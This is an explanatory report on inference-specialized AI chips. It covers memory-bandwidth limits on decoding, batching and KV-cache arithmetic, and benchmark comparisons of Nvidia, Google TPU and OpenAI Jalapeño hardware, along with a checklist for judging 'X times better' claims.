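# Inference-Specialized Chips and the World's Capacity to Serve AI Models

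## How a chip serves a language model and how its output is measured

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer requests. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and inference uses them for every question a user asks and every step an AI agent takes. For years the same chips did both jobs, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and, at Google, its own tensor processing units (TPUs). In January 2026, two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Within eight months, Google had announced TPU 8i, a variant tuned for serving, and OpenAI had published test results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed for inference. Amazon (Inferentia and Trainium), Meta (MTIA), Groq and Cerebras also design chips for inference,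 though some of these chips train models too.

Inference-specialized chips might let the world produce far more AI output by 2030, or they might mostly change whose chips produce it. Telling which requires knowing what a chip does while it answers a question and which of its resources runs out first.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of many numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates each token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which transforms each token separately and usually holds most of the weights.

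Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt and can process all its tokens at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, 70 GB in all, and runs on a chip with 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth and 5 petaFLOPS (5 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second). The chip's figures are rounded but close to those of a recent high-end GPU. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs about 140 billion operations.

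To process a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip reads the weights from memory once, which takes about 9 milliseconds, and does the arithmetic in 28, so arithmetic limits the speed. To generate an answer of 1,000 tokens, it must read all 70 GB of weights a thousand times, which takes nearly 9 seconds, about 300 times as long as processing the prompt. The arithmetic units are busy for about 0.3% of that time.

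The chip also keeps notes, so to speak. For every token it computes attention data called keys and values, and it stores them so that later steps need not compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request at 16-bit precision:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

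The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last is for the two bytes each number takes up. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel and Singh put it at 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for 128,000. GPT-3, an older design, would need 19 GB at the shorter length, because each of its attention heads keeps separate keys and values, while groups of heads in Llama 3 share them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache to roughly a tenth of what the older design needs. Model designers have thus been reducing the load on memory for some time without changing the chip.

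### Why memory bandwidth limits decode

The time for one decode step follows from how much the chip has to read. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, use this form:

memory time per step = (weights + KV caches of all current requests) ÷ memory bandwidth

The full step takes the longer of memory time and arithmetic time, plus any delay from chips waiting on one another. With a single user and a negligible cache, the example chip needs 70 GB ÷ 8 TB/s, or 8.75 milliseconds, per token. That caps the user's speed at about 114 tokens per second, and more arithmetic throughput would not raise the cap. Davies and colleagues likewise found arithmetic units at most 1% busy when few users share the hardware. Hadidi (2026) modeled large deployments in *Should You Split Decode?* and found that doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per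 token by 39–49%, while doubling arithmetic throughput cut it by at most 1.8%.

Chip development has been widening this gap. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. Fetching data from external memory also takes far more energy than an operation on the chip. For an older 45-nanometer process, Patel and Singh cite figures of 1,300–2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits and a few picojoules for an operation.

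To remedy this, the chip uses batching, processing many requests together so that they share each read of the weights. Each conversation still needs its own KV cache. With 64 users and 1 GB of cache each, a step reads 70 + 64 = 134 GB and takes 16.75 milliseconds. Each user gets about 60 tokens per second, roughly half the solo speed, but the chip produces about 3,800 tokens per second in total, more than thirty times as many as with one user.

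### The speed-throughput curve

Other batch sizes give other points on a curve. If the chip has 192 GB of memory, it can hold the weights and at most 122 caches.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 113 | 113 |
| 8 | 78 GB | 103 | 821 |
| 32 | 102 GB | 78 | 2,510 |
| 64 | 134 GB | 60 | 3,821 |
| 122 | 192 GB | 42 | 5,083 |

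The speed-throughput curve shows the most total output a system can produce at each speed per user (called interactivity in benchmarks). A claim that a chip "produces 5,000 tokens per second" means little without the corresponding speed per user.

The curve also depends on the workload. If every conversation needs 10 GB of cache instead of 1 GB, only 12 users fit. Each still gets 42 tokens per second, but the chip's total output drops from about 5,100 tokens per second to about 500. Larger batches don't help here, because each extra user adds another cache to read. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which reads 36 GB of cache for each token it writes when the context is 100,000 tokens long. On Nvidia H100 GPUs at $2 an hour, those reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens.

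To serve one user faster than a single chip allows, an operator splits the weights over several chips, which read them in parallel. Eight of the example chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s, enough in principle for 914 tokens per second. But the chips must combine partial results several times in each layer. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer when the work spans many GPUs, or 320 per token in an 80-layer model. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 3.2 milliseconds to every token and reduce the speed to about 230 tokens per second, roughly twice that of one chip. If each took 1 microsecond, the speed would be about 700 tokens per second.

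These delays probably explain why Erdil expects less benefit from added bandwidth than Hadidi does. For fast serving at short contexts on GPUs, Erdil expects doubling the bandwidth to shorten the time per token by 20% or less. Both results fall within the range of the toy example, where doubling the bandwidth halves the time on one chip but cuts it by only 13% on the eight chips with slow exchanges.

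In real systems, output per watt therefore falls steeply as user speed nears its maximum. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) includes comparison data for Nvidia's GB200 system running the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The system's output falls about a hundredfold, from about 45,000 tokens per second per kilowatt at peak throughput to 427 at its fastest setting, where each user receives 535 tokens per second. Sometimes a slightly lower user speed recovers most of the lost output. For Llama 3 70B at short context, Davies and colleagues calculated that a user speed about 10% below the maximum gave nearly 30 times the output per watt.

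Two chips' curves can also cross, so the speed chosen for a comparison can determine which chip ranks higher. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, measured slightly more output per chip from Google's Ironwood TPU than from Nvidia's B200 at 20 tokens per second per user, and less over most of the rest of the range.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the feed-forward weights into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 8 of 256. This design needs far less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but it doesn't reduce memory needs, because any token can be sent to any expert and so all of them have to stay loaded.

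Batching also becomes less effective, at least for small batches. One request reads 3% of the routed experts' weights, but different requests use different experts. If experts are chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 32 reads 64% of those weights and a batch of 128 reads 98%. Even at 128, each expert processes only about four tokens per step. A sparse model therefore needs a much larger batch than a dense one to process as many tokens per weight read.

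Operators address this by spreading the experts over many chips. *FastAFD* (2026) explains that when the experts are spread over only four GPUs, each GPU holds a quarter of them and has little room left for KV caches, whereas spreading them over 8 to 64 GPUs in one rack gives each a smaller share and frees memory for larger batches. This also increases traffic between chips, which adds to the delays just described.

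### Tokens per joule and cost per million tokens

Two ratios turn a point on the curve into something a data-center owner can use:

tokens per joule = tokens per second ÷ power in watts

cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

The second follows the definition in *Cost per million tokens* by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the InferenceX benchmark. The hourly cost is total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price, power, facility and operating costs over the chip's working life. If the example chip draws 1,000 watts and costs $3 an hour (both figures are assumptions), then at 64 users it yields 3.8 tokens per joule at $0.22 per million tokens. With one user, the same chip and model yield 0.11 tokens per joule at about $7.40 per million.

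In both ratios, the numerator or denominator can change meaning without readers noticing. SemiAnalysis warns that "tokens" may mean output tokens alone or input and output tokens together. In a test with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the combined count is nine times the output count. "Power" may mean the chip's thermal design power (TDP, its rated maximum), its measured draw, or the draw of the whole rack, including processors, switches and cooling. Neither ratio includes the time to first token, which is the wait while the system queues and reads the prompt.

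Customers also value a token more if it arrives quickly. An agent that takes a hundred steps in sequence, for example, has to wait for each one. Erdil found that the prices and speeds providers offered in 2024 roughly fitted a simple model in which a token's value to customers rises with about the cube of its speed. The data were limited, but the fit suggests that some operators will choose to produce fewer tokens from a given chip so that each user gets them faster. They can then use a better chip to give faster answers without increasing total output.

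### More tokens from each read of the weights

Two techniques in software and system layout make chips harder to compare. The first is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. The system keeps the predictions up to the first rejected one, replaces that one, and repeats the process. A statistical acceptance rule guarantees that the output has the same distribution as the main model's own. The technique saves time because decode leaves so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused that checking four tokens takes hardly longer than generating one.

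If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a* and the draft proposes *n* tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is (1 − *aⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *a*), according to Erdil. With *a* = 0.8 and *n* = 4, that is about three tokens for one read of the large model's weights. Erdil estimated that, at a fixed cost per token, this would make Llama 3 70B 66% faster and the larger Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. The gain should shrink when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

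The second technique, disaggregated serving, runs different phases on separate groups of chips, usually prefill on one and decode on another, so that a long prompt doesn't delay everyone else's answers. Hadidi calls this standard industry practice, and SemiAnalysis says the frontier labs run it in production, combined with widely spread experts. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations at equal power, it gave up to 1.29 times the throughput for chatbot traffic and 1.82 times for agents, whose prompts are much longer. However, the system must send each request's KV cache over the network, and the operator has to guess the right ratio of prefill chips to decode chips for a changing mix of requests.

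Decode itself can also be split, with attention on one group of chips and the feed-forward network on another. This appeals to makers of chips with only on-die memory because the feed-forward weights have a fixed size, so a designer can provision for them in advance. The full decode stage can need far more memory, mostly because of the KV cache. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, a 2026 paper, puts the total for the open model GLM-5.2 at over 3 TB per processor group at the largest batch and context the paper models. Nvidia plans this arrangement for its Rubin GPUs and its Groq 3 LPX racks.

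The benefit of splitting decode further, into attention and feed-forward work, is less clear. Data crosses between the two groups of chips twice per mixture-of-experts layer, or 116 times for every token in DeepSeek-V3. Hadidi, who has worked at the inference-chip start-up d-Matrix, compared the designs under a common power budget and found that the finer split had no robust advantage in requests served per kilowatt. Forys and colleagues tested a four-way split, which divides prefill the same way, and it beat the ordinary split only when attention and feed-forward work could run on different kinds of hardware. Nvidia markets its pairing for the fastest tiers of service, where buyers care less about tokens per kilowatt.

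### What a designer can change, and what it costs

An inference chip can be an adaptation of an existing kind of chip. The designer mostly shifts silicon area, power and money from one resource to another, and each shift makes the chip less capable of training models or of running kinds that haven't been invented yet.

**Peak arithmetic** is the natural first thing to cut from a serving chip, because decode uses so little of it. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list 10.1 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for Google's serving chip, TPU 8i, against 12.6 for its training chip, TPU 8t, but the serving chip has more bandwidth, at 8.6 TB/s against 6.5. Tom's Hardware's comparison lists Nvidia's Rubin at 35 petaFLOPS. Cutting arithmetic slows training and prefill, which arithmetic limits. It can also slow decode, because DeepSeek's compressed attention saves memory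 by doing more arithmetic, and Erdil finds that models of that kind often become arithmetic-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

**Lower-precision numbers** reduce the amount of data the chip must read. At 4 bits the example model takes 35 GB, and the single-user ceiling doubles to 229 tokens per second. In practice, network delay cancels much of this gain. In Erdil's model of Llama 3 70B on H100s, going from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit weights raised speed from 83 to 99 to 122 tokens per second, while cost fell more sharply, from $0.70 to $0.37 to $0.23 per million tokens. Ibarra and colleagues note some loss of quality at 4 bits compared with 8. Training generally needs wider formats for at least part of its work, so a chip with only narrow formats is poorly suited to it. Lacking narrow formats can also be a drawback. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's GPUs keep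 their lead over it on 4-bit models.

**More bandwidth per watt** depends mainly on the kind of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor in the same package. Ma and Patterson estimate that its newest generation delivers about 41 GB/s per watt, compared with 4 for ordinary server memory. Supplying the example chip's bandwidth would take about 200 watts with HBM or nearly 2,000 watts with ordinary server memory. But HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the long-term price trend for ordinary memory was downward. Stacking memory directly on the processor could save more energy, but the stack is harder to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic slowly to limit the heat, which suits decode but would severely slow a training chip.

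**More on-chip memory** means more SRAM, which is built into the processor die and is far faster than HBM but holds far less data. TPU 8i has 384 MB of it, three times as much as TPU 8t, and Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it sized this memory for the KV caches of reasoning models. Groq and Cerebras designed chips to hold the whole model in SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon became too large for this approach, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. In Davies and colleagues' calculations for Llama 3 70B at short context, SRAM-only designs can serve each user faster than DRAM designs, but DRAM designs are nearly ten times as cost-effective when users accept slow service. SRAM also takes up die area that a training chip could use for arithmetic.

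**Shorter network paths** reduce the exchange delays. When 1,024 TPU chips are arranged as a three-dimensional grid with wrap-around links, a message may need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a new layout for TPU 8i that reduces this to seven. The grid suits the neighbor-to-neighbor traffic of dense training and extends to 9,600 chips in TPU 8t, while the new layout extends only to 1,152. In TPU 8i, Google also replaced the SparseCores, which handle the irregular lookups common in recommendation models, with a unit that speeds up the combining of results.

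Groq's design uses **less scheduling hardware** than a GPU. A GPU schedules work and allocates contested links while a program runs, whereas Groq's compiler, the software that prepares a program for the chip, sets both schedules beforehand. According to NVIDIA, the timing is exact to the clock cycle, and each chip sends data as soon as it is ready, without negotiating with the receiver. This matters most for small batches, whose messages are so small that negotiation can take longer than the transfer. But a fixed schedule is poorly suited to work that varies with the data, and new models require more compiler work. OpenAI says Jalapeño, which also relies on explicit placement of data, still needs new low-level code for each model family, though its engineers brought three unplanned models to high performance in two months with AI help.

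### From general GPU to inference-only chip

The main chips line up roughly as follows, from the most general to the most specialized.

| Kind of chip | Examples | Does it train models? |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin, AMD MI355X | Yes |
| Custom accelerator for both jobs | Google Ironwood and TPU 8t, Amazon Trainium | Yes |
| Wafer-scale processor | Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes, though its maker now stresses inference |
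| Custom accelerator tuned for serving | Google TPU 8i | It can; Google aims it at serving and late-stage training |
| Chip designed mainly or wholly for inference | Amazon Inferentia, most of Meta's MTIA, OpenAI Jalapeño, Groq 3 LPX | Not its purpose |
| Chip tied to one model or model type | Designs from the start-ups Etched and Taalas | No |

In Hadidi's catalog of 39 accelerators, Rubin, at one extreme, can do about 900 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory. At the other extreme, a tray of eight Groq 3 chips can do about 8, so its arithmetic units rarely wait for data. But the tray holds only 4 GB, while a single Rubin package holds 288 GB. The 134 GB of weights and caches in the worked example would fit on one Rubin package but slightly exceed the capacity of a full Groq 3 rack of 256 chips.

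General-purpose chips have changed too. Nvidia's GPUs now support 4-bit arithmetic, and 72 of them can be linked into a single serving system. StorageReview reports that in 2025 the company also announced CPX, a companion product for long-context inference. A comparison of specialized chips with "GPUs" is therefore a comparison with hardware that Nvidia has already adapted for inference.

Choosing a chip's position on the scale is also a bet on what models will look like over its working life. Ma and Patterson point out that text models that generate many tokens at once by diffusion, as image generators do, would shift the load back from memory to arithmetic. A chip stripped down for decode would then be a poor fit. Hadidi quantified a milder version of this problem. When models and conditions changed, operators who had fixed both their hardware and the way work was divided across it early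 on lost a median 36% of achievable output, compared with 9% for those who could still rearrange the work on the same chips.

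## The GPU baseline and how comparisons are made

Nvidia has released three generations of data-center GPU since 2022, and operators still run all of them. Hopper (the H100 and H200) came first, then Blackwell (the B200 and the improved B300), and Rubin began reaching customers in the summer of 2026. Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs both in ordinary eight-GPU servers and in racks that link 72 of them, called GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds those racks. A chip with ten times an H100's output per megawatt could still produce far less per megawatt than a GB300, so a comparison with "a GPU" means little unless it specifies the GPU model and, because software keeps improving, the date.

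### From Hopper to Blackwell

Much of the public evidence comes from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on about a thousand chips, mostly GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. In its original form, the benchmark fixes the model and the length of each request, most often a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. SemiAnalysis then varies the number of simultaneous requests to trace each system's speed-throughput curve. The benchmark does not fix the serving software or how work is divided between chips. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD help tune their own companies' entries, so a score partly reflects how much tuning a vendor has done.

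*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) reported that GB200 racks had up to 55 times the performance of H100s at 75 tokens per second per user. The GB300 reached up to 65 times the H100's performance when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit. The H100 baseline in the GB300 comparison was optimized with disaggregated serving, widely spread experts and speculative decoding. NVIDIA advertised a smaller gain from InferenceX data, up to 50 times better performance and 35 times lower cost.

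The number format accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of this difference, judging by the step from 65 to 100, though the two maxima may occur at different speeds. The rack's network matters more than the number format, at least at moderate speeds. B200 and GB200 systems use nearly the same GPU, but at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produces almost three times as many tokens as one in an eight-GPU B200 server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly vanishes and the rack costs more per token, because faster service requires smaller batches, which eight linked GPUs can handle without the other 64.

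The B200 also has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H100. Multiplying the three factors gives roughly 11, far short of 100. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the speed chosen for the comparison. Near the H100's top speed, its output becomes very small, so dividing by it gives a very large ratio.

Software updates can move the baseline within weeks. Patel and colleagues saw GB200's maximum throughput rise by 20% in a little over a month, and B200's output per GPU double at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. AMD's MI355X improved by up to two times from December to January. The H200 gained nothing in four months on one common setup because its software was already close to the hardware's limit. Older chips can also fall behind when nobody optimizes software for them. Hopper lacked the low-level code needed to efficiently run Kimi K3, a Chinese open model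 with 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes part of the gap between Hopper and newer GPUs on that model to the missing code.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

Rubin keeps the 72-GPU rack, so a comparison with GB200 or GB300 comes closer to isolating the effect of the chip. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra and twice Blackwell's arithmetic rate at 4 and 8 bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin delivers 5.4 times GB200's output per megawatt and 5 times its output per dollar on the open model DeepSeek R1. The cloud company CoreWeave took the Rubin measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

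The 5.4 needs some care. The article's introduction presents it as a lead over GB200, but the detailed results attach it to GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user. GB200 can't reach that speed at all, and GB300 barely can. CoreWeave itself advertised ten times GB200's output per megawatt, a vendor claim that rests on GB200 software from 2025. The gains at other speeds look quite different. (The ranges at 150 are interpolated from the neighboring figures.)

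| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin's output per MW vs GB300, July 2026 | Rubin's output per MW vs GB200, 2025 | Times cheaper per token than GB200, July 2026 | Times cheaper per token than GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | about 2 | under 3 at low speeds | about 1.5 | just over 2 at low speeds |
| 150 | 2–4 | about 10 | 1.5–3 | nearly 8 |
| 200 | about 4 | about 6 | about 3 | about 5 |
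| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 can't run | GB200 can't run | GB200 can't run |

At 150 tokens per second, GB200 with its 2025 software looks nearly eight times as expensive per token as Rubin. With its 2026 software, the same hardware looks at most about three times as expensive. This implies about a year of software work cut GB200's cost per token by a factor of roughly three to five at this speed. The estimate is rough because CoreWeave supplied the older figures and SemiAnalysis measured the newer ones.

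Rubin's lead is smaller per dollar than per megawatt because the hardware is expensive. Ibarra and colleagues put the owner's cost of a Rubin GPU at $3.57 per hour, against $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. A Rubin GPU therefore has to produce almost twice as many tokens as a GB200 to match its cost per token. For the extra money, buyers mostly get speed. Only Rubin can reach 350 tokens per second per user, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens.

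The fairest estimate seems to be that the new chip roughly doubles performance per megawatt at ordinary speeds. Nvidia also reports up to twice the performance in training (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*).

The figure may rise, because software doesn't yet support some of Rubin's features. One is a compressed format that stores each weight in about 3.1 bits and would fit the weights of Kimi K3 into four Rubin packages instead of six. Another drops half the values in attention as the model runs, which doubles the arithmetic rate for that step. Nvidia has published no accuracy data for the second feature, and CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used it.

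Nvidia claims far larger gains for agentic work. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Rubin had up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower token costs, based on Nvidia's own measurements. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a later article with "67x better Performance per Dollar" for Rubin on agentic work in its headline, but no baseline. The doubling and the thirtyfold gain both compare Rubin with GB300, but they differ in workload, among other things.

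### Tests built from agent sessions

The thirtyfold claim is based on AgentX, the successor to InferenceX's fixed-length test. SemiAnalysis recorded more than 8,000 of its own staff's sessions with coding agents, worth over $3 million in tokens, and released 393 of them as the test (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). To keep the contents private, the team cut each request into 64-token blocks and replaced each block with a code determined by that block and everything before it, so requests that begin with the same text begin with the same codes. When the test replays the sessions, a program fills the blocks with synthetic text that preserves the pattern of repetition.

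The median request has a 142,000-token prompt and a 444-token answer, and the next request typically follows about four seconds later, after the agent has run a tool. About 44% of the sessions also start subagents that work in parallel. Nearly all of each prompt repeats earlier turns, so a system that has kept the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. A test that uses an 8,000-token prompt only once doesn't measure this saving.

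A run starts between 25% and 75% of the way through each conversation, so that the caches hold realistic contents. After a warm-up, the measurement lasts one hour. Testers repeat the run with different numbers of simultaneous sessions to trace the curve. They may move caches to ordinary server memory, within a limit that depends on the share of GPUs in use, but not yet to solid-state drives. For speculative decoding, AgentX fixes the number of accepted guesses at the average that SemiAnalysis measured on real coding tasks for each combination of model and draft model, because a draft model's accuracy on synthetic text differs from its accuracy on real code.

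The ranking of systems can change on this workload. On the open model MiniMax M3, eight-GPU servers with B200s or B300s gave more output per dollar than the 72-GPU racks. The program that assigns requests to GPUs had become a bottleneck in the racks, and nobody had tuned the code for spreading this model across many GPUs. In one GB200 configuration, only 28.8% of the text came from the cache, out of a possible 96%, because sessions kept going to GPUs that didn't hold their data. On another model, Qwen3.5, B300 was 12 times as cost-effective as H100, less than the 35 times Nvidia had advertised.

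Throughput on AgentX should also be read alongside the time to first token. One scheduling change for DeepSeek V4 Pro raised throughput by 141% but lengthened the median time to first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues regard 5 to 10 seconds as the longest wait that could still be called online service.

The 30-times figure is for long sessions, which suit Rubin's larger and faster memory, so a bigger gain than on short prompts is plausible. But "up to" means the figure comes from the best point on the curve. If GB300 was close to its limit there, the ratio would grow, as it did at 300 tokens per second in the DeepSeek R1 test.

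In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Artificial Analysis, another firm that tests AI systems, describes a test that replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set service targets. Forkast reports that the firm developed the test with Nvidia. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 served 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 served 2,600, a ratio of about 24. In the same results, the GB300 served 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 served 1.4, a ratio of about 41.

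MLPerf Inference is older and has long been the standard reference for buyers. An industry consortium, MLCommons, sets the model, the data, a minimum accuracy and, for most scenarios, a limit on response time. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit results in periodic rounds, and other participants can review them. The results give a score for each scenario, not a full speed-throughput curve, and don't include price. The latest round, v6.1, added tests of answering questions from retrieved documents and of running agents on small local machines, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). A separate test, MLPerf Endpoints, published its first round on November 16, 2026. Koparkar claims that its results show a more than tenfold generational gain in throughput per watt on agentic work.

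SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that participants in fixed benchmark rounds often submit software made for the benchmark that customers never run. InferenceX partly avoids this problem by publishing its settings and rerunning its tests as software changes, but it still depends on vendors for access to new hardware.

Few custom chips have taken part in these benchmarks so far. Google submitted TPUs to earlier rounds of MLPerf Inference, and its Ironwood chip joined InferenceX in September 2026, but only on single prompts. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that many TPU customers then asked for AgentX results. OpenAI ran InferenceX on Jalapeño in its own laboratory. SemiAnalysis watched those runs, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The results cover only part of the suite and include no agent sessions. In February, SemiAnalysis promised to add Amazon's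 Trainium3 later in the year.

### Choices that change the ratio

Speculative decoding has one of the largest effects on a comparison. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, estimate that it cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Their main comparison uses it on the GPUs but not on Jalapeño, which puts the new chip at a disadvantage. A vendor that used it only on its own chip could report a threefold gain even if the two chips were equally good. The estimated saving is larger than the speedups Erdil calculated, probably because a system with speed to spare can give up some of it to run much bigger batches.

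The choice of number format can similarly bias a comparison. In the September test, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs when both used 8-bit numbers. That comparison is fair for a customer who needs 8-bit numbers, but one who can use 4-bit numbers also has the option of a faster 4-bit mode on Nvidia's chips, which Ironwood lacks.

The same test ran prefill and decode together on both sides, which also affects the chips unequally. Disaggregated serving helps Nvidia's GPUs at almost every speed, but in the February results it helped AMD's MI355X only at low speeds because the software was not well tuned. Disaggregated serving also allows two ways of calculating throughput per GPU. Suppose eight GPUs handle prefill, eight handle decode, and together they produce 16,000 output tokens per second. That is 2,000 per decode GPU, or 1,000 per GPU overall. InferenceX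 uses the first method for output tokens and CoreWeave used the second, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own data before comparing the two.

The choice of power figure also affects the comparison. SemiAnalysis divides by "all-in" utility power, its estimate of what the whole installation requires from the grid, rather than by the chips' rated power. The estimate covers power that a data center must reserve, which can exceed what the machines use. According to Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Nvidia's Ian Buck has said that software that keeps racks below their power limit lets an operator fit up to 40% more racks into the same reservation. Output per reserved megawatt could then rise by up to 40% even if each token took as much energy as before. Cooling adds a smaller uncertainty because Ibarra and colleagues assume the same overhead for Rubin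 and Blackwell, though Rubin can run on 45°C coolant in buildings without chillers.

Cost comparisons depend on who owns the chips. The hourly figures for Rubin and Blackwell above are owner's costs, while a rental price includes the provider's profit and rises when GPUs are scarce. If a GB300 that costs its owner $2.36 an hour rents for $4 (an assumed price), a company that compares its own chip at cost with a rented GPU gains a factor of 1.7 from that difference alone. Owner's costs still include the supplier's margin. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's advantage per dollar to OpenAI paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. A lower margin reduces the cost per token but doesn't by itself increase the number of tokens produced per megawatt.

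The comparison also depends on the age of the baseline. Someone buying capacity today should compare systems with today's software, which is why Ibarra and colleagues prefer the July 2026 figures. Someone judging the chip design might reasonably compare two products at the same stage of development, new Rubin software with new GB200 software. Both approaches are defensible, but they give very different results at 150 tokens per second. Delivery dates also matter, because OpenAI plans to increase production of Jalapeño gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. By then, it will compete with a Rubin that has had a year or more of tuning.

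Finally, a comparison has to check that the answers are right. While engineers were improving one serving program for agents, they ran a retrieval test with 127,500 tokens of shared text and got only 2 correct answers out of 128. The system had been putting cached data in the wrong places, a fault that a throughput test alone would not have revealed. After a fix, it got all 128 right.

### A checklist for "X times better"

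1. Which GPU is the baseline, and what is the date of its software?
2. What speed does each user get, and is the baseline near its limit there?
3. Do both sides run the same model with the same number format, and do both use speculative decoding?
4. Does the test use short single prompts or long agent sessions, and how long do users wait for the first token?
5. Does the count include input tokens, and does it divide by all the chips or only those doing decode?
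6. Is "power" the chip's rating, its measured draw or the facility's reserved supply?
7. Is "cost" the owner's cost or a rental price, and is it the same kind on both sides?
8. Who ran the test, on shipping hardware or early samples, and did anyone check the answers?

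## Google's TPUs

Google began designing its own AI chips to avoid a shortage of data centers. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball's *TPUv7* (2025), the company realized in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centers to deploy AI at any scale, and its first TPUs went into production in 2016. Later generations were also used to train models, including all of Google's Gemini models. insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) reported that Google presented Ironwood, the seventh generation, as the first TPU designed specifically for inference, but in practice it is used for both inference and training. Anthropic, the largest outside customer, uses it mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

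### How a systolic array multiplies

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which a TPU does in a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. In a two-by-two example, the weights are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.

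1. The 5 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 1 and passes the result, 5, down.
2. The 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3 and adds the 5 from above. The first answer, 23, leaves the grid. At the same moment the original 5 moves right, and the top-right cell multiplies it by 2 and passes 10 down.
3. The 6 moves right. The bottom-right cell multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 and sends out the second answer, 34.

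The next pair of inputs follows one step behind, so all four cells are soon busy at every step. In a full-size array, 256 cells use each input as it crosses, and the running totals never go to memory. This saves energy and leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. TPUs from the second generation to the fifth had arrays of 128 × 128 cells, which did 16,384 multiplications per clock cycle. Since the sixth generation, the arrays have been 256 × 256 and do 65,536 multiplications per cycle.

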